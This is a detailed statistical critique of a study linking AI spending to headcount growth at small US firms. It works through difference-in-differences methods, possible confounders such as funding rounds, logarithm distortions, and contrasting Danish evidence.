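| Administrators as a share of staff | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Firms in information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 54.2% |
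| Average salary | $93,847 | $110,346 |

The paper measures each adopter's growth rate in the month before it adopted, but every never-adopter's in December 2024. A firm that adopted in January 2023 therefore contributes its growth during 2022, when US hiring was much stronger. This difference in dates could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because adopters still grow faster before adoption in a chart that matches the two groups by calendar month, while never-adopters stay comparatively flat.

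The authors also report a comparison with firms that never adopted AI, but they don't rely on it. In that comparison, even low-intensity adopters seem to gain 6.5 percent, while the main comparison finds no detectable change for them. Most of the 6.5 percent is probably growth that was already under way before they adopted AI.

Adopters as a whole are larger than never-adopters, but high-intensity adopters are smaller, averaging 27 employees compared with 104 at never-adopters. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, incorrectly described the heavy adopters as "already larger".

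### Comparing adopters with firms that adopt later

For the main estimate, Kharazian and colleagues use firms that adopt AI later as the control group. A firm that adopts AI in 2025 probably has more in common with a 2024 adopter than a firm that never adopts does. The later adopter's headcount before it adopts gives an idea of how such firms grow without AI. They make this comparison separately within the high-intensity and low-intensity groups.

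They use a method that the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021. It estimates a separate effect for each adoption month g and each later calendar month t:

ATT(g, t) = E[ Y(t, g) − Y(t, 0) | G = g ]

Here G is the month a firm adopted, E means an average over firms, and Y is the logarithm of headcount. Y(t, g) is a firm's log headcount in month t if it adopts in month g, and Y(t, 0) is what it would be in that month if the firm had still not adopted. ATT, the average treatment effect on the treated, is the average effect of adoption on adopters. For example, the effect for g = March 2024 and t = March 2025 is how much larger the March 2024 adopters were a year later because they adopted.

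Y(t, 0) is unobservable for firms that have adopted, so the method estimates the effect from two changes in headcount since the month before adoption:

estimated ATT(g, t) = (average change from g − 1 to t at firms with G = g) − (average change from g − 1 to t at firms with G > t)

The second group contains only firms that adopt after month t. The calculation is repeated for every pair of months within each intensity group, and the results are averaged, with more weight given to adoption months with more firms.

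They also weight the comparison group to match the adopters' mix of sectors. Suppose 80 percent of one month's adopters are Information firms and 20 percent are builders, while the comparison group is half and half. If Information firms in the comparison group grow by 6 percent and builders by 1 percent, the simple average is 3.5 percent. The weighted average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 percent, which is a fairer figure to subtract from the adopters' growth. But the sectors are very broad, so Information includes newspapers as well as software start-ups.

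### Three firms and two methods

Ash, Beech and Cherry are invented firms that would each add two employees a year without AI. At each firm, AI has no effect in the year of adoption, then adds four employees the next year and 12 the year after that.

| Firm | Adopts in | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2023 | 40 | 42 | 48 | 58 |
| Beech | 2025 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Cherry | 2026 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |

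The Callaway–Sant'Anna method gives four estimates, shown here in employees instead of logarithms:

- Ash in 2023 has grown by 2 since 2022. Beech and Cherry have also grown by 2, so the effect is 0.
- Ash in 2024 has grown by 8 and the other two by 4, so the effect is 4.
- Ash in 2025 has grown by 18. Beech has now adopted, so only Cherry is left as a control. It has grown by 6, so the effect is 12.
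- Beech in 2025 has grown by 2 since 2024, and so has Cherry, so the effect is 0.

All four are correct, and their average is 4.

An older method, two-way fixed effects, fits a single equation to all the firms and years:

headcount = firm term + year term + β × (1 if the firm has adopted, otherwise 0) + error

The firm term absorbs lasting differences in size between firms, the year term absorbs changes that affect every firm, and β is meant to measure the effect of AI. For these three firms β is exactly zero, even though AI created jobs at Ash.

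The equation gives the wrong answer because it also uses Ash as a control for Beech in 2025, when Ash's adoption status does not change. Beech adopts AI that year and grows by 2 employees, while Ash grows by 10 because its gains from AI are still building up. AI therefore appears to have reduced Beech's headcount by 8, and in this example that error cancels out the real gains. The problem would disappear if the effect were the same size every year, but Kharazian and colleagues find that the difference between adopters and comparison firms grows over time, so they were right to avoid this method.

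### Parallel trends and pre-period flags

The Callaway–Sant'Anna method gave the right answer because all three firms would have grown by two employees a year without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Within each intensity group and sector, it requires that

E[ Y(t, 0) − Y(g − 1, 0) | G = g ] = E[ Y(t, 0) − Y(g − 1, 0) | G > t ]

The assumption is that the firms that adopted in month g would have grown as much on average as the later adopters if they had also waited. Firms in the two groups don't have to be the same size, because the method compares growth.

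Nobody can check this after adoption, so Kharazian and colleagues check the year before. For each of the 11 months from 12 months to two months before adoption, they estimate how much the difference between the two groups has changed relative to the month just before adoption. They give a month a pre-period flag if the 95 percent confidence interval for its estimate excludes zero.

| Outcome | Low vs not-yet adopters | High vs not-yet adopters | Low vs never-adopters | High vs never-adopters |
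|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | 0 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Entry-level headcount | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Manager-plus headcount | 0 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Engineers | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Staff with a bachelor's degree | 0 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| Staff with an MBA | 0 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

Not-yet adopters are clearly the better control group. For total headcount, low-intensity adopters have no flags when compared with not-yet adopters, but 11 out of 11 when compared with never-adopters. The high-intensity group, which produces the 10 percent gain, has three flags even in the preferred comparison, and the authors acknowledge that its record is less clean.

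Three flags are more than chance would usually produce. If the 11 tests were independent, chance would produce three or more only about 1.5 percent of the time. But the tests share many firms and the same base month, so an unusual base month can cause several flags at once. This makes the true probability higher than 1.5 percent, though the table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.

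A lack of flags is weak evidence that two groups are similar, because small groups have wide confidence intervals and a real difference can easily go unflagged. For entry-level headcount, for example, high-intensity adopters have no flags against never-adopters, the control group that the authors consider unsuitable. The same caution applies to high-intensity Information firms, which have no flags and the clearest gains of any sector, because their estimate is much less precise than the one for all sectors.

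Kharazian and colleagues also present a chart in which adopters and not-yet adopters grow at almost the same rate before adoption. The chart combines the two intensity groups, and about 70 percent of adopters are low-intensity, so it provides little evidence that high-intensity adopters were growing at the same rate as not-yet adopters.

Still, a steady difference in growth probably can't explain the whole result. To produce an average gain of 10 percent over two years, high-intensity adopters would have to outgrow their comparison firms by roughly 10 percentage points a year without AI. The median high-intensity adopter was growing by 8.9 percent a year before it adopted, so the comparison firms would have had to stop growing or shrink. A more plausible alternative explanation is that something else changed at the adopters around the time they bought AI.

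### Funding rounds and growth plans

A funding round is the most obvious candidate. Suppose AI has no effect on headcount at Juniper, the software firm with 20 employees, or at Spruce, which is the same size and adopts AI a year later. Both are high-intensity adopters in the same sector, and neither has grown for a year.

1. In March 2024 Juniper raises $4 million from investors. Its plan is to sell to hospitals and expand to 26 employees.
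2. In April it spends some of the money on AI subscriptions and coding agents, which makes April its adoption month.
3. Hiring takes longer than buying software. Juniper advertises jobs, interviews people and waits for them to leave their old employers. By March 2025 it has 26 employees.
4. Spruce does not raise money until March 2025 and adopts AI in April. In March 2025 it still has 20 employees and counts as a not-yet adopter.
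5. The method subtracts Spruce's growth of zero from Juniper's 30 percent and attributes all 30 percent to AI.

Pre-period checks would flag nothing, because both firms were flat before Juniper adopted. The timing would also look consistent with an effect of AI. Kharazian and colleagues find that gains emerge six to 12 months after adoption, and suggest that firms need time to learn how to use AI. New funding could produce the same delay, because hiring takes time.

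This can also happen without investors. Larch, the logistics company, might win a large contract, buy AI tools to handle the paperwork and then hire drivers. Or a new chief executive could decide to modernise the software and expand the sales team in the same month.

The design rules out several simpler explanations. Lasting differences between firms cancel out because the method measures each firm's growth from its own starting point. A change in interest rates cancels out if it affects both groups equally, and the sector adjustment accounts for a boom that lifts all software firms. The design can't rule out an event that affects a firm's hiring around the time it adopts, if later adopters have not yet had a similar event.

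Funding probably matters when choosing comparison firms. In the launch letter on Ramp's website, Kharazian writes that who funded a firm predicts AI adoption better than its sector does. He thinks AI spreads through networks, as firms learn about it from their investors and other founders. If he is right, the main estimate adjusts for sector but omits a stronger predictor, funding. Big Technology also warned that many of the firms buying AI and adding staff were start-ups or venture-backed companies under pressure to grow.

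However, the paper reports only whether firms had venture backing, so a firm that last raised money in 2019 counts the same as one that raised money the week before it bought AI. Without funding dates, nobody can tell how many adopters did what Juniper did.

### The authors' reply

Kharazian has responded to the objection that the adopters were already growing. He told HRD that their growth accelerates after adoption relative to firms that have not adopted yet, even when the study compares firms growing at similar rates. He also told Herrera that many of the adopters were already growing fast but grew even faster afterwards.

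This is a good answer to the claim that adopters continued on their earlier path. It doesn't rule out funding rounds as an explanation, because they also make growth accelerate. A reader of the Ramp Economics Lab newsletter asked what adopters' hiring looked like in the two years before they invested heavily in AI. The published estimates go back only one year, so they would not show a longer cycle of fundraising and expansion.

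The analysis adjusts only for sector because controls for growth and other firm characteristics, which earlier versions included, did little to improve the pre-period checks.

That is a poor test of whether to control for funding. Juniper and Spruce had identical growth before March 2024, so no control could have improved their pre-period check. Comparing Juniper with firms that had just raised money but had not bought AI would still have corrected the estimate.

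Two better arguments support keeping the controls simple. Each extra control divides the comparison firms into smaller groups, and the high-intensity group is already small. Some controls would also remove part of the effect being measured. For example, if Juniper attracts investors because AI helped it build a better product, adjusting for funding raised after adoption would hide a benefit of AI. Neither argument rules out adjusting for funding raised before adoption.

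### Slow growers stay in the comparison group longer

The adoption date assigned to a firm can also depend on its growth. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a similar problem in an earlier Science study of whether AI helps scientists write more papers. That study dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted.

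Scientists who submit more papers have more chances to be flagged. If each paper has probability p of a flag, the probability of at least one flag among n papers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2, the chance of at least one flag is 20 percent in a month with one paper and 67 percent in a month with five. The adoption month therefore tends to be unusually productive, while the month before, which by definition has no flags, tends to be unproductive. When output later returns to normal, it looks like an improvement on the month before adoption.

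Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 scientists whose output AI did not affect, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The standard test found a false gain 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then flagged abstracts of real papers that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find". Scientists who had "adopted" these words seemed to increase their output by 0.37 log points, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with an AI detector. Newer statistical methods for staggered adoption gave similar results, because the problem comes from the adoption dates.

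Ramp's $100 rule has a milder version of this weakness, because a new hire can push a small firm over the threshold, as with the consultancy that hired a fourth analyst. If this were common, headcount would jump in the adoption month, as the scientists' output did. The estimate for that month is close to zero, so few firms can have crossed the threshold because of a hire that month.

The rule also gradually removes growing firms from the comparison group, leaving the slow growers. This matters most in the high-intensity group, where many firms are small enough that one more subscription would take them past $100. The authors could check for this by excluding firms that were already paying for AI before they met the rule.

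Grading firms by AI spending per employee creates a related problem, even when every headcount is accurate. Poplar, another invented firm, has 20 employees and is about to spend $150 a month on AI. That is $7.50 per employee, just under the boundary of roughly $8, so it would be a low-intensity adopter. If it lays off five people before it adopts, the same $150 comes to $10 per employee, and Poplar joins the high-intensity group, where it serves as a control for earlier adopters. It is in that group only because it shrank, which raises the estimated gain from AI.

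### Adopters that take customers from other firms

The method also assumes that one firm's adoption does not affect headcount at other firms. This assumption fails if adopters take market share from other firms, as Brynjolfsson suggested. Suppose an adopter and a comparison firm each have 50 employees and compete for the same customers. The adopter wins customers from the comparison firm and grows to 55 employees, while the comparison firm shrinks to 45. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, twice the adopter's actual growth of 10%, even though total employment has not changed.

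In the comments on the Ramp Economics Lab newsletter, another reader suggested that the growth came from a competitive advantage that would disappear as more firms adopted AI. Someone, apparently Kharazian, replied that this was possible and "to some extent likely", but that the finding would still be new to people who expected firms that use AI to hire less.

The sample is spread across the whole country and many industries, so few of the comparison firms are likely to compete directly with the adopters. Any customers the adopters took from comparison firms therefore probably add little to the 10 percent. Competition for customers matters much more for what the result implies about the economy, because the adopters could have taken customers from firms outside the study.

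SIEPR appears to report the same finding in a brief, but it leaves out the comparison and writes that employment at firms that adopted AI "grew by 10 percent" over two years. The 10 percent is the difference from later adopters, so these firms' own growth could have been higher or lower than that.

### A comparison group that shrinks with time

Every firm that adopts AI leaves the comparison group for good. The last graded adopters started in December 2025, so the last possible comparison is for November 2025.

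The next table shows which firms can serve as controls for four groups of adopters.

| Adopters from | Controls 6 months later | Controls 12 months later | Controls 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Adopters from August 2023 to December 2025 | February 2024 to December 2025 | February to December 2025 |
| November 2023 | June 2024 to December 2025 | December 2024 to December 2025 | December 2025 only |
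| June 2024 | January to December 2025 | July to December 2025 | None |
| June 2025 | None | None | None |

The estimate for month 24 can therefore use only firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The control group for firms that adopted in November 2023 includes adopters from only one month, while the control groups for earlier adopters cover a few more months.

That single month may contain very few high-intensity firms. If the 1,664 high-intensity adopters were spread evenly from December 2022 to December 2025, about 45 would have adopted each month. If firms' two-year growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average for 45 firms would have a standard error of about 6 points, before any adjustment for sector. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals widen in the later months.

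The remaining controls may also be unusual. To have a headcount in the sample for October 2023, the month before these firms adopted, a control must have spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp since May of that year. It then went more than two years without meeting the AI rule. Some of these controls were probably short of money or not hiring, and others may have paid for AI in ways the rule misses. If the controls grew less than typical firms, the adopters' gain at month 24 will look too large.

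The mix of adopters also changes, which can make the effect seem to grow when it doesn't. Suppose 2023 adopters are 20 percent larger from month 6 onwards, and 2024 adopters gain nothing. If the two groups have equal numbers of firms, the average effect at month 6 is 10 percent. By month 24, only the 2023 adopters remain, so the average is 20 percent. Following only the firms observed for the full two years could avoid this.

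### Data that would separate the explanations

Ramp could run a useful test with the data it already has by repeating the analysis with purchases that nobody expects to create jobs, as Renault and colleagues did with ordinary words. For example, it could date "adoption" to the first three months in a row in which a firm spends $100 on design software or office snacks. If those firms also grew by 10 percent, the AI adopters' gain would probably come from whatever makes firms start spending. If they did not grow, AI would be a much more likely cause.

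Another check would be to leave out firms with outside investors. At least 56 percent of adopters, or about 3,200 firms, have neither venture capital nor private equity backing. A similar gain among the high-intensity firms in that group would show that funding rounds are not the main explanation, though other growth plans could still explain it.

Funding dates would allow a comparison of firms that raised money at the same time but adopted AI at different times. Dated job advertisements would help identify other growth plans. If Larch advertised for 20 drivers in February and bought its first AI tools in April, AI did not cause the plan to hire them.

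The best evidence would come from firms that adopted AI for a reason unrelated to their own plans. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Hampole and others that used firms' historical ties to universities. Where a firm has traditionally recruited may make AI easier for it to adopt, whatever its current prospects. Kharazian and colleagues also cite Stevens's freelance study, which used the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT became available to every firm at once, so Stevens compared firms that had spent different amounts on freelancers before the release.

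Using Kharazian's investor networks as an outside cause of adoption would have the same problem, because the investors who encourage all their firms to use AI also give them money for hiring. Chandar's proposal to give randomly chosen firms a discount on AI would avoid this problem, provided that the discount was too small to pay for new staff.

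## What the linked records showed and how to read the numbers

Kharazian and colleagues estimate that high-intensity adopters had 10.2 percent more staff over the two years after adoption than they would have had without it. For low-intensity adopters the estimate is a fall of 0.6 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper gives its estimates in log points, which are differences in natural logarithms. An estimate of b log points converts to a percentage as

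percentage change = 100 × (e^b − 1)

so 0.097 becomes 10.2 percent. The table shows the main estimates, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters | High-intensity, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | −0.006 (0.016) | 0.097 (0.022) | 10.2% |
| Entry-level headcount | −0.017 (0.018) | 0.113 (0.030) | 12.0% |
| Non-entry headcount | 0.004 (0.016) | 0.074 (0.023) | 7.7% |
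| Manager-plus headcount | 0.010 (0.015) | 0.065 (0.020) | 6.7% |

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. For total headcount at high-intensity adopters, the interval runs from 5.5 to 15.0 percent, so random variation is a poor explanation for the gain. For low-intensity adopters, it runs from −3.7 to 2.6 percent. Any average effect of light AI spending on headcount is therefore probably within a few percent of zero, but the study doesn't show that it is exactly zero. These intervals account for random error but not for possible biases in dates, headcounts and comparison firms.

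The average high-intensity adopter had 26.7 employees, so 10.2 percent is about 2.7 people. At the group's average salary, those extra employees would cost roughly $342,000 a year. A firm of that size paying the group's average of $33.67 per employee a month would initially spend about $10,800 a year on AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites this gap as a reason to doubt that the AI spending caused the growth. The doubt is reasonable, though a cheap tool can still matter a great deal to a small firm. But the money for the extra staff has to come from customers or investors, and the study does not measure revenue.

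### An average over the period, not growth after two years

The "10 percent over two years" figure is the average difference between adopters and comparison firms across every month from adoption to month 24. Because the difference kept growing, it was larger than 10 percent at the end of the second year.

| Months since adoption | Estimate for high-intensity adopters | In percent |
|---|---|---|
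| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7% |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9% |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1% |

The difference passes 10 percent around month 7 or 8. By month 24, it would amount to about 15 extra people at a firm that started with 27.

Joining these six points with straight lines and weighting every month equally gives an average of about 0.19, or 21 percent. The published average is half as large because it gives early months more weight. Nearly every adopter contributes to the estimate for month 0, but only firms that adopted by November 2023 can contribute to the estimate for month 24.

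*Getting Started with the did Package*, the guide to the standard software for this method, uses simulated data in which the true effect is 1 in the first period after treatment, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. One group starts treatment early enough to be observed for all three periods, another for two and the last for one. Weighting by group size, the software's "simple" option, gives an average effect of 1.66, while giving each length of exposure equal weight gives 1.99. Kharazian and colleagues also describe their average as "simple".

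The weighting seems to explain most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.097. If the number of new adopters had risen by the same amount each month from December 2022, the weighted average of the path would be about 0.12. The rest could come from late months with too few comparison firms to produce an estimate, or from months between the published points when the difference was smaller than a straight line implies.

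The guide recommends a third option, which first averages the effect within each group of adopters and then averages across groups. In the simulated example, this gives 1.49. For the Ramp–Revelio data, the result would probably be below 10 percent, because recent adopters, which have had little time to grow, would get more weight.

The same estimates could support a headline of less than 10 percent, 10 percent, 21 percent or 57 percent. The 57 percent figure would be the worst choice because the estimate rises by 0.175 between months 18 and 24, about twice as much as in the previous six months, when few firms remain in the data. The month-12 figure of about 21 percent would be more informative than the average because it describes a specific point in time and draws on many more firms.

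The 20.7 percent difference is also hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. The median high-intensity firm grew by 8.9 percent in the year before it adopted. If the comparison firms grew at that rate, adopters would have had to grow by about 31 percent in their first year with AI (1.089 × 1.207 = 1.31). Some small firms grow that fast, but usually because they have raised money or found a new market.

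The path could also rise without any firm's gain rising, because the mix of adopters changes. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), an early draft of the Callaway–Sant'Anna paper, recommends plotting only groups with a minimum number of periods after treatment. A longer minimum allows a longer path but leaves fewer groups. Kharazian and colleagues could use a minimum of 12 months, which would leave out the most recent adopters but keep the same set of firms throughout the first year.

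### Growth by role

High-intensity adopters had more staff in almost every type of job. The paper's percentages are based on unrounded estimates, so they can differ slightly from the percentages you get by converting the figures shown.

| Role | Estimate for high-intensity adopters | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.098 (0.027) | 10.3% |
| Administration | 0.075 (0.021) | 7.8% |
| Engineering | 0.070 (0.031) | 7.3% |
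| Entry-level engineering | 0.061 (0.026) | 6.3% |
| Customer service | 0.061 (0.025) | 6.3% |
| Marketing | 0.055 (0.029) | 5.7% |
| Science | 0.054 (0.017) | 5.6% |
| Finance | 0.045 (0.024) | 4.6% |
| Operations | 0.022 (0.021) | 2.2% |

The estimates for marketing and finance fall just short of significance at the 5 percent level. The estimate for operations is a small rise that could easily be noise, though the paper calls it the only category that did not grow. The number of staff with bachelor's degrees rose by 10.3 percent and the number with MBAs by 5.0 percent, although both groups have several pre-period flags. There was no detectable change for people with law degrees or PhDs.

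Low-intensity adopters show almost no changes in staffing by role. The exceptions are a 4.1 percent rise in staff with PhDs and a marginally significant rise of about 3 percent in scientists.

Kharazian and colleagues find no strong relationship between a role's exposure to AI and its change in headcount. Customer service and engineering both grew, although they are among the jobs with the highest AI exposure scores. But the role percentages don't reliably show which roles grew fastest, because of how the authors handle zeros.

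### How log(1 + headcount) distorts small numbers

The authors use the plain logarithm for total headcount. For roles, seniority levels and education groups, they use log(1 + headcount), because many small firms have nobody in a particular role and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding one keeps those firms in the data. According to the paper, readers can treat the results as approximate percentages. This approximation works only when headcounts are large.

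| Change in a role | True growth | Growth implied by log(1 + headcount) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Undefined | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 to 11 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 to 110 | 10% | 9.9% |

If a firm starts with y people in a role and that number grows by a proportion g, the implied growth is

g × y / (1 + y)

So 10 percent growth looks like 6.7 percent where y is 2 and 5 percent where y is 1. Headcounts this small are normal in the high-intensity group, where the average firm has 7.7 engineers and about 19 people in all other roles combined. Sales may appear to have grown twice as fast as finance partly because firms have more salespeople than accountants.

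The seniority estimates show a small amount of the same distortion. Entry-level staff made up about 37 percent of the group's employees before adoption. If their number grew by 12.0 percent and the number of other employees by 7.7 percent, total headcount would have grown by about 9.3 percent, less than the 10.2 percent estimated with the plain logarithm.

Firms that hire their first person in a role cause a more serious problem. Chen and Roth (*Logs with zeros?*, 2022) prove that when a treatment changes how often an outcome is zero, changing the outcome's units can make an estimate of this kind any size. They show that multiplying the outcome by a factor *a* changes the estimate by roughly log(*a*) times the treatment's effect on the share of non-zero outcomes.

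Suppose AI adoption raises the share of firms with any customer service staff by two percentage points. Measuring staff in weekly hours instead of people would multiply the staffing figures by 40 and add about 0.02 × log(40) = 0.07 to the estimate. The customer service estimate of 0.061 would then more than double, although nothing about the firms had changed. Chen and Roth re-estimated results from papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the result by more than its original size.

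Revelio's sampling weights make this a practical problem. If each engineer's profile counts as 1.1 people and each nurse's as 4, a firm's first visible profile implies a 110 percent increase in its engineering count or a 400 percent increase in its nursing count.

Chen and Roth suggest measuring the average change as a percentage of the average starting level, or estimating the two kinds of change separately. For customer service, the second approach would mean estimating whether adopters became more likely to have any agents, and then estimating growth at firms that would have had agents whether or not they adopted AI. The 10.2 percent estimate for total headcount doesn't have this problem, because every firm in the sample has at least five employees. The 12.0 percent estimate for entry-level staff depends on log(1 + headcount), but it is probably close because the average firm has about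 ten entry-level employees.

### The mix of staff

The paper also estimates how each group's share of total staff changed, which avoids logarithms. At high-intensity adopters, the entry-level share rose by 1.15 percentage points (standard error 0.58) and the manager-plus share fell by 1.52 points (0.62).

Kharazian's letter presents the 1.15 points as the change at the end of the 24 months, but like the headcount figures it is an average over the whole period. He thinks these firms are looking for people who know how to use AI well, and that recent graduates are a natural group to hire from. Growth alone might also explain the change, since a firm that grows from 27 people to 30 already has a chief executive and a head of finance, and so may need juniors more than managers. A comparison with firms that grew equally fast without AI would help separate the two explanations.

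The evidence for the rise is also thin, because its statistical significance is borderline. Entry-level and non-entry shares must add up to 100 percent, so the two estimates should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The paper gives 1.147 (0.579) and −1.142 (0.591), and labels the first significant at the 5 percent level but the second only at the 10 percent level. The small discrepancy probably comes from randomness in how the software calculates standard errors, yet it is enough to change the significance level.

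The mix moved the other way at low-intensity adopters, which the letter does not mention. Their entry-level share fell by 0.52 points (0.26), their manager-plus share rose by 0.66 points (0.27), and their customer service share fell by 0.27 points. These changes are small and some are equally borderline, but the low-intensity group has 70 percent of the adopters and, going by the average firm in each group, about 96 percent of the adopters' entry-level staff.

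Engineering headcount at the high-intensity adopters rose relative to the comparison firms, but there is no sign that it rose faster than headcount in the rest of the company. Engineers' estimated share of staff fell by 0.55 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.61.

### Only one sector with a clear gain

Splitting the high-intensity adopters by sector leaves one statistically significant result, a 13.4 percent gain in Information.

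| Sector group | Estimate for high-intensity adopters | 95% interval, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.126 (0.058) | 1 to 27 |
| Professional and technical services | 0.069 (0.049) | −3 to 18 |
| Health, education and public services | 0.052 (0.144) | −21 to 40 |
| Industrial, trade, logistics and resources | −0.005 (0.044) | −9 to 8 |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −0.012 (0.041) | −9 to 7 |
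| Finance and insurance | −0.030 (0.080) | −17 to 14 |

The estimates for health, finance, industrial and consumer firms are not statistically significant, but those for health and finance are too imprecise to rule out a gain larger than the headline figure. For industrial and consumer firms, the intervals end below 10 percent, so a gain as large as the headline figure is unlikely.

The Information result is not very precise either. If AI had no effect in any of the six groups, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of at least one result this strong. The study can't show that Information firms gained more than professional services firms, because the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. The low-intensity estimates are not significant in any sector.

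Kharazian and colleagues argue that Information firms benefit first because coding tools are the most mature AI products. If software becomes cheaper to make, a software company has a reason to expand sales and support as well as engineering. The role estimates fit this account, but they would also fit a software company that had just raised money.

### The comparison with firms that never adopted

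Compared with never-adopters, low-intensity adopters gained 6.5 percent (0.063, standard error 0.011) and high-intensity adopters gained 12.6 percent (0.118, standard error 0.015). The authors do not rely on this comparison.

Comparing these figures with the main estimates gives a rough idea of how the comparison firms were growing. For the low-intensity group, using never-adopters instead of not-yet adopters as the comparison raises the estimate by 0.069, which suggests that the not-yet adopters outgrew the never-adopters by about 7 percent. For the high-intensity group, the same switch raises the estimate by only 0.021, which suggests a gap of about 2 percent. These gaps are approximate because the two estimates do not cover exactly the same months.

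It is still surprising, because high-intensity firms were growing faster than low-intensity ones in the year before they adopted AI. High-intensity firms may have grown slowly while they served as controls and sped up only shortly before they bought AI. In that case, part of the 10 percent reflects slow growth at the comparison firms.

### What the authors think happened

Kharazian and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold and a learning curve. In their view, a few months of experiments or a set of chat subscriptions is not enough to reach the threshold. They think firms that invest more still need time to find uses for AI, establish good practices and build the tools into their work before they can expand and hire. HRD reports that Kharazian also attributes the delay to the time workforce changes take to work through an organisation.

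Kharazian also suggests in the letter why adopting AI might lead a firm to employ more people. If AI does work that a small firm would once have had to hire for, the firm can start projects it could not afford before, and those projects need staff. This explanation is plausible and fits the small size of the high-intensity adopters.

The paper says "we don't know" what the mechanism is, but lists faster product development, more productive salespeople, automated customer support, better targeting and new business lines as possibilities. It adds that firms that have worked it out have no reason to share the answer.

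The learning-curve idea can be tested by comparing firms that adopted AI in 2023 with those that adopted it in 2025. The later adopters had better tools and could copy what had worked elsewhere, so if learning causes the delay, they should have started growing sooner after adopting. If the delay is the time it takes to recruit people, it should be about the same for both groups.

The letter also advises business owners who have seen no benefit from AI to "keep at it". The study offers little support for this. It groups firms by their first three months of spending and never regroups them, so it has no separate estimate for firms that started small and spent more later. The average over two years for firms that started small is close to zero.

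### Common versions of the result

In early December 2026, the Ramp Economics Lab website still showed the original figures of 10.2 and 12.0 percent, but many accounts of these numbers differ from the tables.

The first key takeaway in Kharazian's letter is that firms that adopt AI grow headcount by 10.2 percent, with the gain coming entirely from high-intensity adopters. SIEPR cites the finding twice, once with a similar qualification and once without. The 10.2 percent gain applies to the 1,664 high-intensity adopters, which are 7.7 percent of the firms in the sample. Because these firms are small, they employed only about 44,000 of the sample's 2.5 million workers, or 1.8 percent. Averaging the two intensity groups, weighted by number of firms, gives a gain of about 2.5 percent for all adopters, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 5 percent.

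Several accounts report the 12 percent rise in entry-level headcount as a rise in hiring, although the paper does not estimate hiring. The Ramp Economics Lab site also labels the 10.2 percent rise in total headcount "hiring growth." HRD describes the 10.2 percent as growth in white-collar headcount, but it covers everyone Revelio counts, including warehouse workers and builders. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* says entry-level roles were the main source of the growth, but they account for only about half of it, or roughly 1.2 of the 2.7 extra people at the average firm.

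The broadest claim, "AI isn't killing jobs", has the least support. Kharazian softens it to "not in the overall sense" in his subtitle, and he told Herrera that he found neither job gains nor broad job losses outside the high-intensity group. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, praised the researchers for not overclaiming, which is fair to the paper's methods section but not to the letter's headline. The paper's conclusion that its evidence contradicts chief executives who blame layoffs on AI also goes too far, because an average over thousands of mostly small firms cannot show why any one company dismissed people.

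The estimates cover firms that bought AI, but workers can also lose jobs at competitors or fail to find a first job anywhere. Lisa Simon, one of the paper's three authors, was more careful about a month later in Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), where she says demand for highly exposed occupations is falling in general even as companies that successfully adopt AI tools grow.

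Even among adopters, the data don't rule out substantial job losses. Low-intensity adopters employed about 768,000 people, so their interval of −3.7 to 2.6 percent corresponds to a range from about 28,000 fewer jobs to about 20,000 more. The gain at high-intensity adopters is about 4,500 jobs. These conversions are rough because the study gives a firm with ten employees the same weight as one with a thousand.

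## Results from studies that identify AI-using firms in other ways

Researchers without payment records have identified AI-using firms through surveys, job advertisements, résumés and earnings calls. Several studies show slower hiring at these firms. Results from Denmark contrast most sharply with the gain in the Ramp–Revelio data.

### A Danish survey joined to wage records

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, linked Statistics Denmark's annual survey of firms' technology use to an official monthly register of every wage payment in the country. Eurostat dropped the AI questions from the European version of the survey in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the economists can tell which firms first used AI in 2023.

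AI users were larger than other firms from the start, so the economists compare each firm with its own past:

1. They fit a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 and extend it forward.
2. Each month, they measure how far the firm's employment is above or below that trend.
3. They compare the average deviation of the 2023 adopters with that of firms in the same detailed industry that reported no AI use.

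Adopters were about 6 percent below trend relative to the non-users after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). These smaller adopters were about 15 percent below trend by late 2025, while larger adopters stayed on trend.

A firm can be below trend and still grow. The June version of the study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reports employment growth at both adopters and non-adopters. It covers about 4,000 firms and estimates the two-year gap at 8 percent, or about 14 percent after reweighting the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size and pay.

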